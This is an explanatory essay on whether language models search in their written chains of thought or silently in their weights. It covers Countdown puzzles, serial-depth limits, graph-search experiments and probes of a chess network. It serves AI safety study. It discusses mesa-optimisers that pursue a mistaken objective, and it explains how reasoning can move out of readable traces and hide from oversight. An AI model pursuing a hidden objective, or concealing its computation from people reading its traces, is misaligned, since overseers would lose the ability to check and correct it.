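# Search in the written reasoning of language models and search inside their weights

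## What does it mean for a language model to search?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are language models that write a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When given a hard problem in mathematics or programming, the model proposes an approach, works through it, finds a mistake, abandons the attempt and tries another. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure search, and programs that play chess or plan routes have used it for decades.

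It is less obvious whether the word "search" fits language models. A model might find its answer by writing out a chain of thought. It might also have worked out the answer in its internal arithmetic before writing the chain of thought, and that arithmetic might include a search that is never written down. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to oversee models by reading what they write. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a problem small enough to follow by hand.

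Countdown, a number puzzle named after a British television game, is such a problem. The player must combine a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to reach a target. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reaching 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7. One solution is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. Checking it takes a line of arithmetic, but finding it is harder because there are many possible sequences of operations. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) counts four operations for every pair of numbers still available. Starting with four numbers, there are 24 possible first moves, then 12, then 4, or 1,152 sequences in all.

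### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The values the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, but the weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while the model is in use.

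A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and starts another forward pass on the longer text. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can lead to many different texts.

An attention head can draw on activations at earlier positions, but only on those that come from lower layers than its own. A result that emerges in the last layer therefore has one way back to the first, which is to become a written token. (Looped networks, which run the same layers several times before each token, blur this line.)

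### How training makes a reasoning model

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers usually add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer, giving a reward if it is correct.

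*Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial that reproduces the method on a small scale, trains a model with three billion weights on Countdown and tests its reward program on the 65 puzzle. One function checks that the reasoning and the answer are each in the proper tags. Another extracts the equation from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it uses 19, 36, 55 and 7 exactly once each and equals 65, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm samples several outputs for each puzzle, compares each output's reward with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make the above-average outputs more likely. The model solved about a quarter of its puzzles at step 100 and about half at step 450.

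Neither function depends on what the reasoning contains. In one of the tutorial's test cases, the reasoning includes 55 + 36 − 19 + 7, which equals 79. In another, it consists of three dots. Both outputs then give the right equation and earn full marks. RLVR tends in practice to produce long traces (a trace is the text a model writes before its answer) with checks and changes of approach, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

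### What counts as search

A process is a search if it generates candidates, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to choose among them or to decide where to continue. In Countdown, a candidate can be a complete equation or a single move such as 55 + 36 = 91. The process can evaluate a candidate by checking whether it reaches the target or by estimating how promising the resulting position is. It then stops, continues from that position, or abandons it.

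Gandhi and colleagues describe search in more detail, with a vocabulary that includes the current state, the goal, the queue of unexplored states, the order in which to explore them, the pruning of unpromising branches, and backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state to continue differently. Backtracking is the easiest of these to notice in a trace, but search doesn't require it. A breadth-first search keeps several partial solutions open and advances them together, so it doesn't need to return to an earlier state.

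An amortised policy is a learned mapping from situations to good actions, and it acts without considering candidates. The word comes from accounting and applies here because the effort of finding good actions goes into training and benefits every later use. For Countdown, such a policy might contain the rule "add the two largest numbers and subtract the two smallest". With 19, 36, 55 and 7, the rule gives 65 immediately. In another puzzle from Lee and colleagues, the target is 28 and the numbers are 20, 14 and 40. No combination of additions and subtractions reaches 28, so a model needs another rule or a search to find 40 × 14 / 20.

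Recalling a stored answer is simpler still. The 65 puzzle and its solution are on the public web, in both the paper by Lee and colleagues and *Mini-R1*. A model whose pretraining text included either page might reproduce the equation from memory.

Practical systems often combine search with amortised computation. According to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), naive search in chess is computationally intractable and brute-force memorisation is futile even at scale, and the strongest engines combine a search over moves with a neural network that estimates the value of positions. These engines compare moves by search, using amortised estimates of each position. Most of what follows about language models concerns similar mixtures, so it is usually more useful to ask how much of the computation is search, and where it takes place, than to ask whether a model searches.

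### The same answer with and without a visible search

Gandhi and colleagues trained models on text that a conventional search program generated, including its dead ends. An abbreviated trace in that style for the 65 puzzle could look like this:

```
Target 65. Numbers: 19, 36, 55, 7
  55 + 19 = 74          left: 36, 7, 74
    74 - 7 = 67         left: 36, 67
      67 + 36 = 103     not 65
      67 - 36 = 31      not 65
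    back to 36, 7, 74
    74 - 36 = 38        left: 7, 38
      38 + 7 = 45       not 65
      38 - 7 = 31       not 65
  back to 19, 36, 55, 7
  55 + 36 = 91          left: 19, 7, 91
    91 - 7 = 84         left: 19, 84
      84 - 19 = 65      target reached
```

This is explicit search because the candidates, the tests and the returns to earlier steps are all written out. The first branch looks promising because 67 is only two away from the target, but the player still has to use the 36. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same problem, where the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which matches the target exactly but fails because the 3 is still unused.

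If the text contained only the last three lines of arithmetic (55 + 36 = 91, 91 − 7 = 84, 84 − 19 = 65), the model would still be reasoning in writing, but the text would show no search because it would contain no rejected candidates. This difference affected results when Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on half a million puzzles, one on search texts and the other on clean solution paths like these three lines. On new sets of numbers, the search-trained model solved 51.27% of the puzzles and the other solved 25.73%, even though only 57% of the search texts ended in a solution.

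Finally, a model may write only "55 + 36 − 7 − 19". It might have examined several combinations in its activations and kept the one that worked, which would be implicit search. It might instead have applied the rule about the largest and smallest numbers, or recalled the equation. The tokens and the reward are the same in each case. Even this short answer takes several forward passes, and once the model has written "55 + 36", the problem left for the remaining passes is easier than the original one.

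Further behavioural tests can rule out some of the explanations. A model that recalls answers should fail on puzzles it was not trained on, and a model that uses a crude rule should fail where the rule does not apply. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes cases in which such tests exposed a shortcut. In one, models doing arithmetic without written steps treated operations as if their order made no difference. They did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. In another, models had to use two facts in succession to answer a question, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed direct associations between the question's subject and the answer.

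Success on new puzzles is weaker evidence about whether a model searches than failure is, because a rich enough set of learned rules will also generalise. From the outside, those rules may look exactly like a quick search.

### Why safety researchers asked the question

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which predates reasoning models, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal algorithm, not on what its behaviour achieves. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

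Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network searches too, there are two objectives, the one that guided training and the one that guides the network's own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and describe two dangers. The network might search powerfully even though its programmers never intended it to, and take extreme actions as a result. Or its objective might differ from the intended one in a way that didn't show during training. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

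Whether a network searches or follows learned rules matters because it affects how the network can fail in unfamiliar situations. Learned rules may fail there, but a search can still find an effective way to pursue its objective, even if that objective is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument about when training should produce search in the first place. They measure optimisation power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let training have *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a policy of its own. Producing a network that can perform *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*). The remainder goes into tuned rules, and training has to spread it over all *N* tasks, so the power that bears on any one task is

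(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

When there are few kinds of task, tuning is the better choice. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks while *x* keeps its full value, because a search at run time concentrates on the task at hand. For a smooth *f*, the best balance is where *f*′(*x*) = *N*, so that one more bit of run-time search requires *N* more bits of training. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that every task needs a completely distinct policy. Countdown has millions of instances if every set of numbers and every target counts separately, yet the single rule about the largest and smallest numbers solves many of them.

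They also expected that a penalty on computing time would discourage search in the network, and that the ability to store intermediate results would encourage it. Both points apply to reasoning models, because a trace stores intermediate results and gives the model more forward passes in which to compute.

Backtracking through a number puzzle does not make a model the dangerous system described in the 2019 paper. The model's objective, reaching 65, comes from the prompt and lasts only until the model answers. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search provides enough structure for a coherent objective, but added in a footnote that they did not know whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

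### What the weights contribute to a written search

The model generates every line of the Countdown trace above through forward passes. It opens with 55 + 19 rather than one of the other 23 first moves, but it writes no reason for the choice. The weights made that move probable, and sampling selected it. The model also never tries 67 × 36 and never rules it out in the text. Something in the network gave that candidate a low probability, which amounts to unwritten pruning.

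Gandhi and colleagues deliberately divided the search between the written text and the network. Their training texts spell out the current state, the goal, the order of exploration, the returns to earlier states and the checks against the target. They leave out the heuristics, the estimated values of states and the reasons for pruning, so the network has to develop its own. The network also has to predict the result of each arithmetic operation, which a conventional search program would calculate, and their model made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

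Gandhi and colleagues contrast their own approach with tree-of-thoughts systems, in which an outside program runs the search and calls a language model to propose and rate steps. A reasoning model has no such program. It uses the same weights to propose each step, carry it out, evaluate it and determine whether to go back, with the text as its working memory.

A model's evaluation of candidates can therefore be wrong even when its written search looks thorough. In one of the traces that *Mini-R1* reproduces, the model has to make 45 from 59, 80 and 66. On its second attempt, it adds 59 and 66 to get 125 and writes that subtracting 80 would give 45. It then rejects this correct answer because 80 is too large to fit well. Its next three attempts are all rearrangements of 80 − 66 + 59, which equals 73. The model then returns to 59 + 66 − 80 and accepts it.

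Lee and colleagues traced part of the mechanism behind the written check. They trained a three-billion-weight model on Countdown by RLVR until it wrote every attempt as an equation followed by "(this works)" or, if the attempt missed a target of 28, for example, "(not 28)". When an attempt is correct, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads direct at least a tenth of their attention to the target's position in the prompt. Turning off just three of those heads disabled the check in nearly all of 300 test cases. The model reached the right number, marked it as wrong and went on writing. The words "this works" therefore depend on a comparison that the model makes in its activations before it writes them.

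Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result is narrow. Other small sets of heads have the same effect, which suggests that the three heads are a critical part of a larger mechanism. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, because the target is in the prompt and the network only has to compare two numbers. Judging a step in a proof or a plan draws on general knowledge, and the researchers could only speculate about where in the network that happens.

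A written search can be very short if the weights already produce good candidate steps. A model that always opens with 55 + 36 can skip the first nine lines of the trace and write only the clean path. Further training can therefore move work from the text into the weights without changing the answers, and a reader who sees only a short, tidy trace cannot tell how much the network searched before it wrote the first line.

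### Measuring attempts and looking inside

Researchers often measure what a model's weights can generate with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of *k* sampled attempts. A model that solves the 65 puzzle in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty. That success counts towards pass@k whether or not the model could have picked out the right attempt by itself. Because the checking program evaluates the attempts, a high score at large *k* is evidence that the model can generate correct candidates, but little evidence that it can judge them.

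Other methods work on the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from them. Lee and colleagues trained probes to predict, just before the verdict, whether the Countdown model had found a solution. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate at every layer after the first few. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

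To test whether a model's activations affect its behaviour, researchers have to change them. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that they add while the model runs to make some behaviour more or less likely. When Lee and colleagues used the directions from their probes as steering vectors, they could make the model write that it had found a solution when it had not, or the reverse.

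Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other and observes what changes. For example, the inputs could be the puzzle with the target 65 and a version with the same numbers but the target 79. If copying activations from the 79 run into the 65 run makes the model reject 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 and accept 55 + 36 − 19 + 7, then those activations carry the target to the model's check of its answer.

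With such methods, researchers can test a claim of implicit search even when a system writes nothing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. They found the network's future moves encoded in its activations, and when they altered those activations, the network moved differently.

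## What can a network work out without writing anything down?

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning must do all its computation in its layers, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. Each layer can build on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. Computer scientists call this limit serial depth. The model can still do a very large amount of calculation, because each layer performs many operations in parallel.

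Such a machine can add eight numbers quickly. It adds four pairs at once, then adds the four results in two pairs, then adds the last two, which takes three rounds instead of seven. It is poorly suited to repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large number, squaring that remainder, and so on for, say, a thousand rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a general way to run the rounds in parallel.

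Writing gets around the limit because each written token starts another forward pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens can run up to 6,000 layers in sequence, as long as the tokens carry the information that later passes need.

### How deep is one forward pass?

Counting layers is a rough measure, because it is often unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can carry out between two points that people can read, such as two tokens. An operation on two numbers counts as one step. Adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because separate pairs can be added at the same time.

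One worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function again, for a depth of 4. The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, which brings the total depth to 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same procedure gives a depth of at most 4,490 operations for the version with one billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, each at the longest text it can handle. Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 operations in the largest model.

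Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vectors and *S* the length of the text. (They allow more work per operation, so their figures run lower than those for Gemma above.) A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the vectors would add only 240, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

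By this measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have gotten most of their additional serial steps from longer traces.

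### Theorems with and without written steps

Theorists describe the limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length, using a number of gates at most polynomial in that length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, and each can take any number of inputs. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no trace can solve only problems in this class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how this limit changes when the model may write intermediate tokens, with the number of layers fixed and the input length *n* growing.

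| Written steps | What transformers can solve | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ | Cannot decide in general whether one node of a directed graph leads to another |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with about log *n* of memory | Still cannot decide the graph question |
| About *n* | Every task that a finite-state machine can do, and possibly somewhat more | Can follow the order of five cups through a long series of swaps |
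| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Can decide the graph question, for which about *n*² steps are enough |

The results on what transformers cannot do depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. The results on what they can do come from a construction in which each written token records one step of a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, and attention to earlier tokens serves as the machine's memory.

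That construction needs a somewhat idealised transformer. Each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects and gives none to the rest, and a position cannot attend to itself. Each layer can also normalise a chosen part of its input, whereas standard designs normalise all of it. The numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. The upper limits in the table do not depend on the special attention and normalisation.

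Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that the number of bits per value stays constant, which is closer to real hardware. With no written steps, or only logarithmically many, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack MAJORITY gates. With *T* written steps, and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve.

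They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel. The other three, composing permutations (the five cups), repeated squaring and working out the output of a given logic circuit, are inherently serial as far as anyone knows. The networks solved these serial tasks when they could write a trace, provided they had more than a small minimum number of layers. Without a written trace, they needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

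Theorems of this kind are easy to misapply. For example, Pan and colleagues' survey lists parity, the question whether a string contains an odd number of ones, among the problems that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve. But parity is a form of modular addition, which belongs to TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for it in practice. A classical result shows that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity on inputs of every length. Whether a fixed-depth transformer can compute parity therefore depends on the assumed precision, and even a network that must fail at some length can succeed at every length tested in an experiment.

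The same caution applies to larger models. A proof about growing inputs doesn't give the length at which a particular 60-layer network fails, and a proof about the worst case doesn't show how the network does on typical ones. A proof that suitable weights exist is also no evidence that training finds them. The strongest positive result allows a polynomial number of steps, which Merrill and Sabharwal note is probably intractable for a large model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, also covers traces of unlimited length, with which transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

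### A small network that learned to search a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied what training does find. They gave small transformers the edges of a directed graph without cycles, in random order, and a start and goal vertex. The network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal in one forward pass.

Simple proofs have the same structure. In one of the researchers' examples, mammals have fur, anything with fur sheds, mammals are warm-blooded, and anything warm-blooded can shiver. The task is to prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver. The right first step is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" is also true but leads only to shedding. The network has to look two steps ahead to tell which step is right, and the researchers call this number of steps the problem's lookahead.

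Random graphs were poor training material because nearly all of them have a lookahead of one or two. A network trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. The researchers therefore built a balanced set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple cues didn't help. After 883 million training examples from this set, a network with six layers could solve graphs with up to 41 vertices and lookaheads of up to 20 almost perfectly. Another network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but no higher.

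To recover the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered the attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. They then used activation patching to find out which vertices each important weight depended on, and repeated the analysis for 2,000 inputs. In the trained networks, the activations at each vertex's position held a set of other vertices reachable from it. Each layer merged this set with the set held at a vertex on its edge. For example, if vertex 1 leads to vertex 3 and vertex 3 leads to vertex 5, merging their sets adds vertex 5 to the set for vertex 1. Each layer did this for all vertices in parallel. The analysis found no such pattern in an untrained network.

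Merging covers long paths in few layers. On a path of 16 edges, each vertex starts with information only about the vertices one edge away. If reach doubles with every layer, it extends to 2 edges after one layer, 4 after two, 8 after three and all 16 after four. A search that writes down one edge at a time needs 16 written steps for the same path, even if it never takes a wrong turn.

Exact layer counts depend on the construction. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi combine silent and written search: their network writes out a depth-first search, but searches ahead silently in each pass before choosing the next vertex. With *k* layers, for *k* of at least three, it can search 1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges ahead. Six layers give 9 edges and seven give 17, so the 16-edge path takes seven layers, some of which only collect the edges from the prompt. In *Transformers Provably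 Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that *L* layers of a simplified transformer can handle distances up to 3^*L*, so three layers would be enough for that path. The networks in the experiment were less efficient than any of these constructions. They often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed.

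The less encouraging results came when Saparov and colleagues made the graphs larger. With eight layers and 14 training runs for each size, the share of runs that learned the task at all fell towards zero. Larger networks didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, the researchers saw no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed to find the solution. (In most runs tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which ordinary language models do not allow, but a version closer to ordinary models scaled no better.)

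Writing the search out helped only partly. When the task was to continue a written depth-first search, three layers were enough for every graph size the researchers tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall.

Ye and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their analysis, training graphs within a network's capacity push it towards the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond that capacity push it towards a crude rule based on how many connections each vertex has. When trained only on graphs within capacity, their networks learned the algorithm. But capacity can't fully explain the failures Saparov and colleagues found, because eight layers of doubling would cover 256 edges, far more than any path in a graph with a few dozen vertices. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer network can learn written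 depth-first search and apply it to new graphs, given carefully chosen training data and an idealised version of training. The failures therefore seem to reflect a problem of learning more than a limit of the architecture. All these networks are tiny next to commercial language models, and Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger ones might behave differently.

### What large models can answer immediately

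For large models, the evidence comes from making them answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In work from late 2025 and 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models this way on relatively easy competition maths problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them. It solved 51% when Greenblatt put irrelevant text, such as a row of counting numbers, between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

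The filler text contains no reasoning, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute, and the answer can draw on activations from all of them. It adds no serial depth, because activations still travel only upwards through the layers, so any benefit must come from more parallel computation. The ability to benefit from filler appears to be new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks, and warns against extrapolating from that result to larger models.

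Questions that chain several facts together test serial steps more directly. In one of Greenblatt's examples for Redwood Research, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. It has to retrieve the age, 86, and then the element, radon, without writing the age down. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5.

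A two-step question has one join between facts, and a three-step question has two. If each join succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini would answer 36% of the three-step questions, close to the actual figure. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives about 10%. On this rough model, even Gemini would get a chain of five facts, which has four joins, right 13% of the time, although each fact is easy to recall.

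Here too, a direct association between subject and answer can replace the intermediate step. To prevent this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, remove questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers taught models invented facts by further training. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

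Two look-ups in a row can be difficult even for a network whose depth runs to thousands of operations. The network can use a fact only in the layers above the one where it becomes available, and the weights that hold the next fact may be in lower layers. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which early layers identified the intermediate fact and later layers used it. Many errors occurred because the intermediate fact emerged too late, and experimenters could correct some of them by copying it back into an earlier layer and running the rest of the network again. The same constraint could also explain the failure with two invented facts, if further training stored both in the same layers.

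*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found no benefit from reasoning training, which rewards solving hard problems, when models return a decision after a single forward pass. On items that need reasoning, open models with 27 billion weights were right 62–70% of the time, and models with four or nine billion were right 53–60% of the time. Every model did 21 to 38 points better on items that a single pass can solve. The researchers then trained one such decision model from two starting points, a base model and a version of the same model that had already learned to think before answering. Starting from the reasoning-trained version did not close the gap. Its earlier training had apparently improved what it could do while generating tokens, which a one-pass answer doesn't use.

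*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted benchmarks by how much serial depth they seem to need and compared direct answers with written reasoning. On the two mathematics benchmarks in the deep category, all three models tested did much better with written reasoning. This agrees only loosely with the theory, because a complexity class describes problems of unlimited size and a benchmark is a finite list. Pan and colleagues cite a review of 20 benchmarks with a similar pattern, in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic.

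### How much search could fit in one pass

The multi-step questions above require no search because each is a single chain of look-ups with no alternatives to reject. A score of 60% on them is therefore weak evidence of how many candidates a model can compare silently. The graph experiments are better evidence, and they show that a complete search of a small graph can fit in a few layers. Space becomes the constraint before depth does. Ma and Sojoudi point out that an exact depth-first search of *N* vertices must distinguish 2^*N* possible sets of visited vertices, which takes about *N* bits, so it is feasible for a few dozen vertices but not for many millions.

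Countdown also needs more breadth than depth. A puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, although each operation takes several layers. Covering the 1,152 possible sequences is harder. In the graph task, every vertex has its own tokens in the prompt, where the network can build up a set of reachable vertices. The intermediate numbers in Countdown have no tokens until the model writes them, so a search without writing would have to fit all its candidates into the vectors of a very short prompt. Learned rules that discard most candidates early would make this more feasible. In principle, a model could solve such a puzzle without a written trace, though a trace may help a great deal.

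A network has to write down intermediate results when a task contains a long chain of dependent steps and no shortcut exists. If the usual conjectures hold, such tasks include repeated squaring, running a computer program line by line, following a long shuffle and some kinds of planning. For planning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the general problem of choosing a sequence of actions in a world with chance events, which computers can solve in polynomial time but low-depth circuits probably cannot. A 60-layer network that completed one round of squaring in every layer would still need at least 167 forward passes for 10,000 rounds. The safety argument for reading traces relies on tasks like these.

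Many tasks fall between the two. They would fit into one pass, but a given model can do them reliably only in writing. Two-step questions are in this group for every model that Greenblatt's figures cover. Learning to do such tasks without writing can take a lot of training data. Pan and colleagues report that the amount needed to chain *k* facts silently grows exponentially with *k*, although starting with easier examples reduces it considerably. Training a model to do several written steps in one pass can move tasks out of this group, and Sheffield and colleagues note that it leaves the network's depth unchanged.

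## What search has been found inside trained networks?

A network with enough layers for a silent search may still have learned something simpler. To find out whether a network searches, researchers take one that performs well and look inside it for the parts a search would need. They have done this in some detail for chess, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and rhyming verse.

### Four tests for implicit search

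Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Evaluation is the hardest part to establish, so it helps to ask separately whether a network compares candidates and whether a bad evaluation makes it change course. That gives four tests:

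- Representation: do the activations contain information about future moves or states?
- Causal effect: does changing that information change the choice in the expected way?
- Comparison: does the network hold several candidates and choose among them?
- Revision: does a bad evaluation make the network drop or alter a plan it had begun to form?

Finding that a network represents future tokens is the weakest evidence that it searches. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task needs no planning. Finding that the representation affects what the network writes is stronger evidence, but the network could still be following a single habitual continuation. Search differs from such a habit only in that the network compares possible continuations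 and revises its choice.

### Chess in a single forward pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally pairs a neural network with a conventional tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it turns a position into a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. Without the tree search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

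The network treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so each square has its own activations. The researchers could therefore predict which squares' activations should affect the network's choice of move if it looks ahead. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so if the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move.

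Jenner and colleagues tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. They altered each board slightly, choosing changes that disrupted Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a drop of that size takes a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle (excluding the altered square and the destinations of the player's two moves) lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes a move from 50% to about 37%.

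They also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, in layer 12, often carries information from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

Other heads attend along the moves of one type of piece, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the researchers stopped the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the follow-up move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that had more moves still to come. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

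Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up move's destination. It gives each square *y* the score

(*U h*<sub>*y*</sub>) · (*V h*<sub>first</sub>) + *c*,

where *h*<sub>*y*</sub> holds the activations on that square, *h*<sub>first</sub> holds those on the first move's destination, and *U*, *V* and *c* come from training. The highest-scoring square was the right one 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights managed 15%.

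Leela thus passes the tests of representation and causal effect, at least on puzzles chosen because they seem to demand looking ahead. A chess search also has to consider the opponent's best reply, but patching the square of that reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding it doesn't make the player's own move look worse. They also examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

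Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran that test on the same network. He collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. The two moves had follow-ups on different squares. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if the network compared the two lines, and it is the best evidence of comparison in chess.

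Cruz also found that probes could predict the destination of the fifth move ahead, counting both players' moves, and, much less accurately, that of the seventh, which seems to be close to the network's limit. The mechanisms varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in lines that didn't. A neighbouring head had a similar role in longer lines without a mate.

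Revision is harder to establish here. The evidence would have to show that the network favours a line in its middle layers but not in later ones, and that what happens at the end of the line causes the change. Cruz's patching experiment shows that information about one line affects the choice of another, but it doesn't isolate this kind of change.

The case for an amortised policy comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate a chess engine's evaluations. Their network approaches grandmaster strength without using a search program during play. On the simplest reading, training compressed the engine's searches into a very large set of learned rules.

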